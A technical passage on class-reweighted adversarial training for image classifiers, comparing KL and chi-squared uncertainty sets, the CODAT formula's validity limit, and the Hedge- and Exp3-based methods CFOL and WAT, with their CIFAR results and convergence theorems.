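$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=-\frac1K\sum_k\ln(Kp_k)\le\tau .$$

The same method now gives

$$p_k=\frac{a}{b-R_k},$$

where $b$ is a number above the largest risk and $a$ makes the weights sum to one. At the same radius of 0.42, $b$ is about 0.86 and the weights are 0.07, 0.07, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.63. The weighted error is again about 0.67. The worst class gets more weight than under the exponential formula, the second-worst gets clearly less, and the easiest gets slightly more.

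The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters more as the radius grows. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)$ never exceeds $\ln K$, about 1.61 for five classes, so at that radius the set is the whole simplex and the weighted error reaches 0.80. $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)$ becomes infinite when any weight reaches zero, so every class keeps a positive weight at any finite radius. At a radius of 1.61, the worst class has a weight of 0.92 and the weighted error is 0.77.

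Fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), the method proposed in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, puts equal weights first in its KL constraint, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},w)\le\tau$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the equal weights and $w$ the class weights. The proof in the supplement uses the same order. The worst-case weights of FAAL's stated problem are therefore the reciprocal ones, rather than the exponential weights usually associated with KL.

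FAAL takes this order from statistical work, including that of Bennouna and colleagues, which aims to guard against sampling error. In that work, the first distribution is the one observed in $n$ samples, and the second is a candidate for the true distribution. The probability that the true distribution lies further than $r$ from the observed one falls roughly as $e^{-rn}$, which gives a principled way to choose the radius. This reasoning does not carry over well to CIFAR-10, whose class proportions are exactly equal by design and so have no sampling error. FAAL's radius is better understood as a choice of how far the weights may move.

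### Chi-squared sets and CODAT's formula

Zhi and colleagues measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, which for equal reference weights is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,u)=K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\le\tau .$$

The chi-squared divergence from uniform class weights is a multiple of the squared straight-line distance from them, so for three classes the chi-squared set is a disc centred on the middle of the triangle. Class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT) relies on a simple formula for the worst case. The CODAT paper derives this formula with Lagrange multipliers, but *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives a shorter derivation.

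Write each weight as $p_k=1/K+d_k$. The shifts $d_k$ sum to zero, so the weighted risk is

$$\sum_k p_kR_k=\bar R+\sum_k d_k(R_k-\bar R).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the length of the vector of shifts times the length of the vector of deviations $R_k-\bar R$. The constraint limits the first length to $\sqrt{\tau/K}$. The second is $\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the class risks. Multiplying them gives CODAT's objective:

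$$\bar R+\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{Var}(R)} .$$

The inequality is exact when the shifts are proportional to the deviations, which gives the weights

$$p_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\right).$$

In the example, the class risks have mean 0.50 and variance 0.033. At $\tau=0.3$, the objective is $0.50+\sqrt{0.3\times0.033}\approx0.60$, and the weights are 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.38. These weights increase linearly with the risk, whereas KL weights curve upwards.

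The following table compares the sets. They are not matched in size at these settings, so the last column reflects the chosen limits more than the sets' shapes.

| Set | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared, $\tau=0.3$ | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| CFOL's floor, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
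| $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert u)\le0.42$ | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(u\Vert p)\le0.42$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| CVaR, cap of 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Full simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

For small radii, the KL and chi-squared sets are nearly the same, apart from a difference in scale. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that most smooth divergences resemble chi-squared close to the reference distribution, so a small set defined by any of them acts like a penalty on variance. In this range, the chi-squared distance is about twice the KL divergence. The chi-squared weights in the table, for example, are at a distance of 0.3 from equal weights and have a KL divergence of 0.147. A radius of 0.3 is therefore a different restriction in a paper that uses KL than in one that uses chi-squared.

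### When the formula stops being valid

The derivation of CODAT's formula makes the weights sum to one and stay within the radius, but it doesn't prevent them from being negative. Zhi and colleagues list non-negativity among the constraints in their proof and then solve the problem without enforcing it. Their theorem requires only that the variance be finite.

Duchi and Namkoong supply the missing condition. The formula is exact if and only if the weights it produces are all non-negative. The lowest-risk class has the smallest weight, so only that class needs checking. In the notation used here, the condition is

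$$\tau\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(\bar R-\min_k R_k)^2}.$$

For the example this is $0.033/0.20^2=0.825$. At that radius the formula gives the easiest class zero weight, and at larger radii it gives a negative weight. The next table compares the formula with the true worst case over non-negative weights.

| Radius $\tau$ | Formula | True worst case | Weight the formula gives class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
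| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.08 |
| 0.825 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.745 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.863 | 0.800 | −0.24 |

At $\tau=4$ the formula gives a weighted error higher than that of the worst class, which is impossible for any mixture of classes. Zhi and colleagues calculate that putting all the weight on one class corresponds to a distance of $K-1$, which is 4 for five classes. At that radius the set contains the whole simplex, so the correct answer is the maximum, 0.80. The formula can overestimate but not underestimate, because dropping a constraint cannot lower a maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* therefore states the result as an upper bound and defines the divergence as infinite for negative weights. Duchi and Namkoong also bound the error by $\tau$ times the range of the losses.

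Lowering an upper bound on the worst case is a sensible way to train, but a negative weight gives the bound a gradient with the wrong sign. The weight $p_k$ is the rate at which the objective changes with $R_k$, so if an easy class has a negative weight, the objective falls when that class gets worse. Suppose that the error of class 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and nothing else changes. At $\tau=0.3$ the objective rises from 0.600 to 0.609, as it should, but at $\tau=4$ it falls from 0.863 to 0.846. Training could then lower the objective by damaging the best class, a defect that a plain variance penalty also has. CODAT avoids this defect within its valid range because it derives its penalty from a set of nonnegative class weights.

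Some methods deliberately allow negative weights. *Re-weighting based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) uses a chi-squared set that includes "quasi-probabilities", which may be negative. It aims to penalize differences between groups, so lowering a favoured group's advantage counts as progress. CODAT's stated aim is to train for the worst class distribution, and a negative weight has no meaning in a distribution.

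How often the condition fails in practice depends on the pattern of the class risks. Multiplying all the risks by a constant does not change the limit, so narrowing the gap between classes does not by itself make the formula more likely to hold. The limit is lowest when one class is very easy and the other $K-1$ are equally hard. It is then $1/(K-1)$, or 0.11 for ten classes, and the formula holds for any radius below this value, whatever the risks. The limit is about 0.41 for ten evenly spaced risks, and 1 when half the classes have the same low risk and the other half the same high risk.

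Zhi and colleagues chose $\tau=0.3$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and $\tau=0.8$ for the larger WideResNet-34-10 (they write the radius as $\eta$). With evenly spaced risks, 0.3 would be valid but 0.8 would not. They also tried values from 0.1 to 2.0 with the ResNet-18. As the radius grew, average robust accuracy fell steadily, while worst-class robust accuracy rose and then fell, and very large values could make training fail. They attribute this to an overly conservative model. Negative weights are another possible cause, since much of the range they tested lies above the limit for evenly spaced risks. Testing this would require comparing the formula with the true worst case at the same radius.

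Duchi and Namkoong applied the formula to the losses of $n$ individual examples, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The condition then holds with high probability when $n is large enough. CODAT applies the formula to ten class risks with a fixed radius, so more data does not help in the same way.

The exact solution is not much harder to compute. The correct weights have the form $p_k=\max(0,\,a+bR_k)$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to satisfy the two remaining constraints. A program can apply the formula, remove the classes with negative weights, and solve again for the rest within the same radius until no weight is negative. At $\tau=2$, this leaves only the two worst classes in the example, with weights of 0.28 and 0.72.

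### How large the sets are in practice

$\gamma$, $\tau$ and the cap are on different scales, but they can be compared by the largest weight each set allows any one class. For CFOL this is the ceiling $c$. For the chi-squared set it is $\big(1+\sqrt{\tau(K-1)}\big)/K$. For FAAL it has to be found numerically, by giving one class as much weight as the radius permits and dividing the rest equally. The table lists these maximum weights for CIFAR-10, where equal weighting gives each class 0.10.

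| Method | Setting | Largest weight on one class |
|---|---|---|
| CODAT, ResNet-18 | $\tau=0.3$ | 0.26 |
| CODAT, WideResNet-34-10 | $\tau=0.8$ | 0.37 |
| CFOL | $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.55 |
| FAAL | $\tau=0.5$ | 0.57 |
| WAT | full simplex | 1.00 |

FAAL's much smaller radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-100 allows a maximum weight of about 0.08, which is still eight times an equal share. The weights during training may stay well below these maximums.

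The method with the smallest set does not have the worst results. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Zhi and colleagues, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.3% for CODAT, 30.9% for WAT and 22.1% for CFOL. The methods differ in too many other ways for this ranking to show the effect of the set alone.

Varying the limit within one method is more informative. Pethick and colleagues ran CFOL on CIFAR-10 three times for each of three values of $\gamma$ and tested it with 20-step PGD. The first row below is standard training, also repeated three times.

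| Training | Largest weight on one class | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 2.5 |
| CFOL, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.19 | 51.1 ± 0.2 | 27.2 ± 3.3 |
| CFOL, $\gamma=0.7$ | 0.37 | 50.9 ± 0.4 | 29.7 ± 1.4 |
| CFOL, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.55 | 50.1 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |

Allowing the worst class up to 0.19 of the weight, about twice its equal share, produced roughly two thirds of the widest setting's gain. The differences among the three CFOL settings are small compared with the variation between runs. This agrees with Li and Liu's fixed-weight experiment, in which a moderate weight worked better than a large one. On CIFAR-10, at least, much of the benefit seems to come from a modest shift of weight towards the hard classes, which even a small uncertainty set permits.

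## No-regret reweighting: Hedge, CFOL and WAT

Shifting weight towards the hard classes requires a rule for updating each class's weight during training. CFOL and WAT both take theirs from the theory of repeated games, in which a player who knows little about an opponent can still do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy.

### Training as a repeated game

The two "players" are parts of a training program. The model player adjusts the network to lower the weighted risk, and the weight player adjusts the class weights to raise it. In round $t$, the weight player sets the weights $p^t$, the model player supplies a network with parameters $\theta_t$, and the value of the round is the weighted risk $\sum_k p_k^t R_k(\theta_t)$. The class risks $R_k(\theta_t)$ count as losses for the model player and rewards for the weight player.

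The weight player fails if it puts all the weight on whichever class was worst in the previous round. The earlier example of cats and dogs, where 60% of the attacked images of each class are ambiguous, shows why. Suppose the network adapts fully to each choice of weights. With all the weight on cats, it labels every ambiguous image "cat", so its error is 0 on cats and 0.60 on dogs. The weight then moves to dogs, and the errors swap. The weighted error is zero in every round, although the network is always wrong on 60% of one class.

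Regret measures this failure. The weight player's regret after $T$ rounds is the total that the best single class would have earned, minus the total that the weight player did earn. In the example each class has an average error of 0.30, so the regret is 0.30 per round. Dividing the definition by $T$ and rearranging it gives

$$\max_k\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_k(\theta_t)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^t R_k(\theta_t)\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

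The left side is the risk of the worst class, averaged over the rounds. The first term on the right is the weighted risk, which training lowers directly. If the regret per round is close to zero, lowering the weighted risk also lowers the worst class's average risk. Both methods therefore use a no-regret algorithm for the weights. The equation applies to the average over all the networks produced during training, not to the last network.

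### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They describe a gambler who divides his stake in every race among several friends who bet for him, and who wants to do almost as well as if he had given everything to the luckiest one. After each race, Hedge multiplies each friend's share by $\beta^{\text{loss}}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, then rescales the shares to sum to one, which shifts money away from the friends who lost more.

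The weight player wants the opposite, since a class with a high risk $R_k$ is a good choice. Treating $1-R_k$ as the loss turns the factor into $\beta^{1-R_k}$. The rescaling cancels the constant $\beta$, which leaves $\beta^{-R_k}=e^{\eta R_k}$ with $\eta=-\ln\beta$. The update for class weights is therefore

$$p_k^{t+1}=\frac{p_k^t\,e^{\eta R_k(\theta_t)}}{\sum_j p_j^t\,e^{\eta R_j(\theta_t)}} .$$

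The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly one round changes the weights. If the weights start equal, class $k$'s weight is proportional to $e^{\eta S_k}$, where $S_k$ is the sum of the class's risks over all rounds so far.

The table shows three rounds on the five-class example with $\eta=1$. The risks in rounds 2 and 3 are invented, on the assumption that training on the new weights lowers the risk on the hard classes and slightly raises it on the easy ones.

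| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, round 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Risks, round 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weights, round 2 | 0.161 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.217 | 0.265 |
| Risks, round 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Weights, round 3 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.176 | 0.230 | 0.317 |
| Risks, round 3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
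| Weights, round 4 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.252 | 0.340 |

By round 3, class 4 has become the worst class. Its weight then grows faster than class 5's, but class 5 still has the largest weight because Hedge counts past rounds as well as the latest one. Counting past rounds prevents the abrupt switching seen in the cats-and-dogs example, but it also keeps a class's weight high for some time after the class has improved.

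The weighted risks in the three rounds are 0.500, 0.514 and 0.523, which add up to 1.54. Putting all the weight on class 5 would have given 2.10, so the regret is 0.56, or 0.19 per round. Freund and Schapire prove that with a suitable $\eta$ the regret per round shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{(\ln K)/T}$, for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. For ten classes, their bound is about 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the losses after seeing the weights, which is necessary here because the network's losses depend on the weights.

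However, Hedge requires the risk of every class in every round. With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 network updates. Applying Hedge exactly after each update would require attacking all 50,000 training images each time, instead of 128. CFOL avoids this by estimating the risks from the images it is already training on, while WAT updates the class weights only once per epoch and measures the risks on a smaller set.

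### Exp3: learning from one class at a time

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) consider a gambler who faces $K$ slot machines and learns only the payout of the machine they play. Their algorithm, Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), is Hedge with estimated rewards. When Exp3 is used to set class weights, each machine is a class and its payout is the network's loss on an attacked image from that class.

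If Exp3 draws class $y$ with probability $p_y$ and observes a loss $\ell$, it uses the estimates

$$\tilde R_y=\frac{\ell}{p_y},\qquad \tilde R_k=0\ \text{ for every other class } k .$$

Division by $p_y$ compensates for how rarely a class comes up. Class $k$ is drawn with probability $p_k$ and contributes nothing the rest of the time, so for an image drawn at random from the class, the expected estimate is

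$$p_k\cdot\frac{R_k}{p_k}+(1-p_k)\cdot 0=R_k .$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased. Without the division, its expected value would be $p_kR_k$, and a class could gain weight merely because the program was already sampling it often.

Single estimates are very noisy. Suppose a class has an error rate of 0.30 and a weight of 0.01. With the zero-one loss, the estimate is 100 whenever the program draws the class and the network makes a mistake, which happens 0.3% of the time, and it is zero otherwise. The mean is 0.30, but the standard deviation is about 5.5. In general, for losses between 0 and 1,

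$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R_k^2\big]=p_k\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]}{p_k^2}\le\frac1{p_k},$$

which has no upper limit as $p_k$ approaches zero.

Exp3 therefore mixes in equal weights, which gives the floor $p_k\ge\gamma/K$ described earlier. No estimate can then exceed $K/\gamma$, and its variance has the same limit. With five classes and $\gamma=0.5$, the class in the example would have a weight of at least 0.10, and the standard deviation would fall to 1.7 or less. Because Exp3 keeps sampling every class, it also detects if a class that looked easy at the start gets worse.

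Sampling one class at a time weakens the regret bound. The bound of Auer and colleagues grows as $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for Hedge. The value of $\gamma$ that gives their bound is about 0.001 for ten classes and ten million rounds. It is this small because choosing classes uniformly at random half the time would give up much of the possible gain.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, nevertheless mix uniform sampling and the learned weights equally. Their method, focused online learning (FOL), assigns a weight to every training image and aims to lower the largest loss on any single image. They argue that when the model player can keep its total loss small, as in their setting, heavy mixing slows convergence only by a constant factor. CFOL applies the same idea to classes, which reduces the number of weights on CIFAR-10 from 50,000 to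 10.

### CFOL

Pethick and colleagues start CFOL with every class's score $w_k$ at zero, so all the weights are equal. The algorithm then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a class $y$ with probabilities $p$, then draw one of its training images, with each image equally likely.
2. Attack the image with PGD and update the network on the attacked image.
3. Set $\tilde R_y=\ell/p_y$, and set the estimate for every other class to zero.
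4. Add $\eta\tilde R_k$ to the score $w_k$ of each class.
5. Turn the scores into learned weights, $q_k=e^{w_k}/\sum_j e^{w_j}$.
6. Mix in equal weights, $p_k=\gamma/K+(1-\gamma)q_k$, with $\gamma=0.5$.

In practice the program draws 128 classes at once to form a batch. Steps 3 to 6 take almost no time compared with the attack and the network update.

The network minimizes cross-entropy, but step 3 uses the zero-one loss, so the scores record only whether the network misclassified the attacked image. This keeps the rewards between 0 and 1, as the theory of Exp3 requires, and stops a few very confident mistakes from dominating the weights. But because the two players then use different losses, their game is not quite the one that CFOL's objective describes.

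The experiments use a step size of $\eta=2\times10^{-6}$. When the CIFAR-10 classes have equal weights, one mistake raises a class's score by $10\eta$, which increases its learned weight by about 0.002%. Such small steps average out the noise. If each image counts as one round, an epoch adds roughly $50{,}000\,\eta R_k=0.1R_k$ to the score of class $k$. If one class's robust error is 0.5 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other class grows by about 5% per epoch and doubles in about 14 epochs.

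**The sign of the update.** The paper prints step 4 with a minus sign, $w_k-\eta\tilde R_k$, which would take weight away from the hard classes. In the first round of the five-class example, Hedge with a minus sign would give the worst class a weight of 0.146 and the best class 0.240. The sign is almost certainly a misprint. In their proof, Pethick and colleagues treat the losses as rewards and bound the regret

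$$\sum_t\langle u,\tilde R^t\rangle-\sum_t\langle q^t,\tilde R^t\rangle ,$$

where $u$ is any fixed set of weights and the brackets denote a weighted sum over the classes. To keep this quantity small, $q$ has to favour classes with high losses. Their plot of the learned weights on CIFAR-10 also shows CFOL sampling the hardest classes most often, which the printed update could not produce.

Other evidence also suggests that the minus sign in CFOL's printed algorithm is an error. The usage example in the official code, *Class focused online learning (CFOL)*, passes $\eta$ times the mistakes to the class sampler as a positive quantity. This is consistent with adding it to the scores but does not prove it. Auer and colleagues use a positive exponent for rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler make the same error in their text, which lowers the weight of difficult images, but their pseudocode multiplies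 the weight by $\exp(+\eta\ell/p)$. CFOL's minus sign may come from that text, or from the original Hedge, where it is correct because the gambler wants to avoid losses. Anyone who implements CFOL from the printed algorithm should change the sign.

Pethick and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with 7-step PGD for 200 epochs and tested them with 20-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$. They selected the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images.

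| Dataset | Training | Clean average (%) | Clean worst class (%) | Robust average (%) | Robust worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.4 | 63.3 | 51.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CFOL | 83.1 | 68.3 | 50.1 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 56.3 | 6.0 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CFOL | 55.9 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| STL-10 | Standard | 70.2 | 37.3 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| STL-10 | CFOL | 68.3 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 12.3 |

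CFOL's gain on the worst class of CIFAR-10 cost 1.3 percentage points on average, whereas on STL-10 the average rose slightly.

The CIFAR-100 result is much less impressive. Each class has 100 test images, so 4% of a class is four images. Average accuracy over the 20 worst classes rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, a gain of about 25 images, while the network classified nearly 300 fewer images correctly over the whole test set. CFOL helped the worst class much more on clean images, raising its accuracy from 6% to 25%.

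CIFAR-10 accuracies are lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Worst-class robust accuracy was 12.6% for standard training and 20.7% for CFOL, with averages of 46.4% and 44.4%. CFOL's worst-class gain is about as large as before, but the CFOL network still fails on about four out of five attacked images in its worst class. This network may not be the one in the table above, because its clean accuracies match those of a CFOL run with a larger step size.

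Pethick and colleagues also tested whether the weights need to change during training. They ran standard adversarial training once, used the resulting class accuracies to set fixed weights, and trained again. This did not improve worst-class robust accuracy, which was 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on $\gamma$. But it was a weak test of fixed weights, because their formula applies a softmax to the negative accuracies, and a softmax hardly separates numbers between about −0.74 and −0.23. With $\gamma=0.5$, the worst class would have a weight of about 0.12, compared with 0.10 under equal weighting.

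### Sampling or reweighting

CFOL applies its weights by changing how often each class appears. A program can instead draw classes equally often and multiply the loss on each image of class $k$ by $Kp_k$. If $g_k$ is the average gradient on class $k$, the expected gradient is the same for both:

$$\sum_k p_k\,g_k=\sum_k\frac1K\,(Kp_k)\,g_k .$$

The official code offers this as an option, and the usual algorithm for group DRO works in the same way.

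Sampling and reweighting produce different batches. Suppose that one of ten classes has the maximum CFOL weight of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. With sampling, a batch of 128 contains about 70 images of the heavy class and 6 of each other class. Reweighting uses about 13 images of each class and multiplies the loss by 5.5 for the heavy class and by 0.5 for the rest. More than half of the gradient's weight therefore falls on about 13 images, which makes the gradient noisier.

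Sampling also has disadvantages. Over an epoch, it would use each of the 5,000 images in the heavy class five or six times and only half of the images in the others. Random cropping and fresh attacks make the repeats differ, but the network still gets more chances to memorize that class's images. Sampling also changes the mix of classes on which batch normalization, a standard component of ResNets, computes its averages, even though the classes are balanced at test time.

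Sampling each class with probability $1/K$ also bounds the weight player's loss estimates, since the estimate for the sampled class is $K\ell$, which never exceeds $K$. Exp3's floor is then no longer needed to control the variance, and $\gamma$ only determines how much weight the objective gives to the average.

On CIFAR-10, reweighted CFOL had 31.0% robust accuracy on its worst class and 49.6% on average, compared with 32.0% and 50.1% for the sampling version. The one-point difference on the worst class is well within the variation between repeated CFOL runs. The average varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, less than the half-point difference here, so sampling may preserve average accuracy slightly better, but Pethick and colleagues report no repeated runs of the reweighted version.

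### WAT

Li and Liu's WAT applies Hedge without Exp3's estimates. It measures every class's loss, but only once per epoch and on a small validation set. For validation, they take 300 images per class out of the CIFAR-10 training set, leaving 4,700 per class, and 30 per class out of CIFAR-100's, leaving 470.

The loss $L_k$ is the TRADES loss averaged over the images of class $k$. A class can therefore gain weight because the network misclassifies its clean images or because attacks change the network's output. The extra choice, the average over all images, has the number 0 and the loss $L_0$. WAT starts with a weight of $1/(K+1)$ on each of the $K+1$ choices. Each epoch has three steps:

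1. Train the network on the weighted loss $\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_kL_k^{\text{train}}$.
2. Attack the validation images and compute $L_k^{\text{val}}$ for each class and for the average.
3. Add these losses to the running totals $S_k$ and set $w_k=e^{\eta S_k}/\sum_j e^{\eta S_j}$.

The printed algorithm treats an epoch as one gradient step, but the experiments used batches of 128, so each epoch contained several hundred steps. At the end, Li and Liu select one of the saved networks by their validation losses.

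The average choice spreads its weight equally over all the classes, so the real weight of class $k$ is $w_k+w_0/K$. With the same risks as in the Hedge table, the average would have a weight of 0.155 after three rounds, and the real class weights would be 0.126, 0.139, 0.172, 0.244 and 0.319. Without the average choice, the worst class would have 0.340. This protection fades if one class stays clearly worse than the average, because that class's total keeps growing faster than the average's and $w_0$ shrinks towards zero. CFOL's floor, in contrast, always reserves the same share for equal weighting.

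Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 10-step attacks and compared WAT with TRADES and with three methods that aim for similar accuracy across classes. The figures below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| FRL, reweighting only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| FRL, reweighting and larger perturbations | 45.9 | 26.1 |
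| Cost-sensitive learning | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| WAT | 46.0 | 30.1 |

WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and lowered the average by 2.6. Cost-sensitive learning came within a point of WAT on the worst class, but its average was almost six points lower. FRL had nearly the same average as WAT, but its worst-class accuracy was four to five points lower. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, WAT raised worst-class accuracy from 20.9% to 30.7% and lowered the average from 51.2% to 49.1%.

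Li and Liu combine the two accuracies in a measure $\rho$, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. For WAT in the table, $\rho$ is $8.4/21.7-2.6/48.6\approx0.33$. The measure is unreliable when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is close to zero. On CIFAR-100 under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, the reweighting version of FRL scored 0.90 by raising worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a gain of one test image. WAT's reported improvement over the other methods on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack is at least one percentage point, so it may also be a single image.

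### How the two methods differ

| | CFOL | WAT |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for the weights | Mistakes on attacked training images | TRADES loss on attacked validation images |
| Classes measured at each update | Only those in the batch | All |
| Frequency of updates | Every batch | Every epoch |
| Data set aside for the weights | None | 300 images per class on CIFAR-10 |
| Use of the weights | Sampling | Reweighting |
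| Protection for other classes | Half of the weight always equal | Average as an extra choice |

Despite their different update frequencies, WAT and CFOL have nearly the same effect on a class's exponent per unit of loss over an epoch. WAT's CIFAR-10 results use $\eta=0.1$, so each epoch adds $0.1L_k$ to the exponent. CFOL adds about $0.1R_k$ per epoch, with a step size 50,000 times smaller. WAT's weights can still move faster, because the TRADES loss of a class can exceed 1 and an error rate cannot.

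The source of the signal probably matters more. CFOL weights classes by their error on training images, which a network can memorize. If it memorized the cat images, the training error for cats would fall and CFOL would stop giving the class extra weight, even if the network still failed on new cats. Validation images avoid this problem, but WAT uses the same few in every epoch. An error rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 300 images and 7 points with 30. This sampling error does not average out, because Hedge adds the same error every epoch. If 30 unusually hard images made a class's loss look 0.07 too high, then after 100 epochs at $\eta=0.1$ its weight relative to the other classes would be about twice what it should be.

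The original results do not show whether CFOL or WAT is better, because the two were compared with different baselines. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy by 8.1 points over standard adversarial training, which scored 12.6%, while WAT raised it by 8.4 points over TRADES, which scored 21.7%. The experiments also differed in the attacks used in training, the number of epochs and the rule for choosing the final network.

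## What the convergence theorems guarantee

CFOL and WAT each have a theorem about the worst class's loss. Both theorems use the repeated-game identity that the worst class's risk, averaged over the rounds, equals the average weighted risk plus the weight player's regret per round. Hedge and Exp3 keep the regret small, but the weighted risk depends on how well the network learns. CFOL's theorem assumes that the network learns well, while WAT's bound still includes the weighted risk.

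### CFOL's theorem

Pethick and colleagues count each sampled image as one round. Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the network misclassifies the attacked image in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. Their main assumption is a mistake bound, a number $C$ such that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\le C$$

for every possible sequence of classes and images. They also require $C\ge K\ln K$, which is only 23 for ten classes.

The theorem concerns $m$ networks drawn at random from the $T$ that training passes through. With $\gamma=1/2$, a suitable step size and $\Lambda=\ln(2K/\delta)$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

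$$\max_k\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}R_k(\theta_{t_j})\ \le\ \frac{6C}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{4K\Lambda}{T}}+\frac{(1+2K)\Lambda}{3T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{m}}+\frac{2\Lambda}{3m}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the robust error rate of class $k$ on the training images.

The proof starts with the regret of Exp3. For any class $k$ and any step size $\eta\le\gamma/K$,

$$\sum_t\tilde R_k^t-\sum_t\langle q^t,\tilde R^t\rangle\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta K}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\sum_t\ell_t .$$

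The left side is the estimated total loss for class $k$ minus the estimated total loss for the learned weights. The last term on the right comes from the squares of the noisy estimates. The sampled class $y$ contributes $q_y(\ell_t/p_y)^2$, and mixing in equal weights ensures $1/p_y\le K/\gamma$ and $q_y/p_y\le1/(1-\gamma)$. The last term grows with the number of mistakes, not the number of rounds, so heavy mixing does little harm if mistakes are rare.

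The mistake bound comes in next. With $\gamma=1/2$, the learned weights earn at most $2\ell_t$ in each round, so they earn at most $2C$ in total. The estimated total for any class is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+4\eta KC+2C .$$

The step size $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(4KC)}$ makes the first two terms equal and gives $4\sqrt{KC\ln K}+2C$. Since $C\ge K\ln K$, this is at most $6C$.

The last part of the proof is a concentration argument, needed because the argument so far bounds the estimated losses, while the theorem concerns the actual class risks. Pethick and colleagues use a Bernstein-type inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms can stray from its expected value, given the variance and the largest possible size of each term. Here the variance is at most $2K$ and the size at most $1+2K$, which gives the second and third terms of the theorem. They apply the inequality again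 to bound the difference between averaging over all $T$ networks and averaging over $m$ of them, which gives the last two terms.

### The bound on CIFAR-10

CFOL trains for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, which is about ten million rounds. With $\delta=0.05$, the second and third terms of the theorem then add up to 0.005, so the noise from sampling one class at a time is negligible over a full run.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the first term, $6C/T$, exceeds 1. This happens if the network misclassifies more than one in six attacked training images over the whole run, because $C/T$ is at least the average error. Pethick and colleagues report an average robust error of almost one half on CIFAR-10, which would make the first term about 3. They measured that error on test images, and the training error can fall lower late in training, but $C$ also includes the early epochs. If the training error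 were 0.5 for the first 100 epochs and zero for the rest, the first term would still be 1.5.

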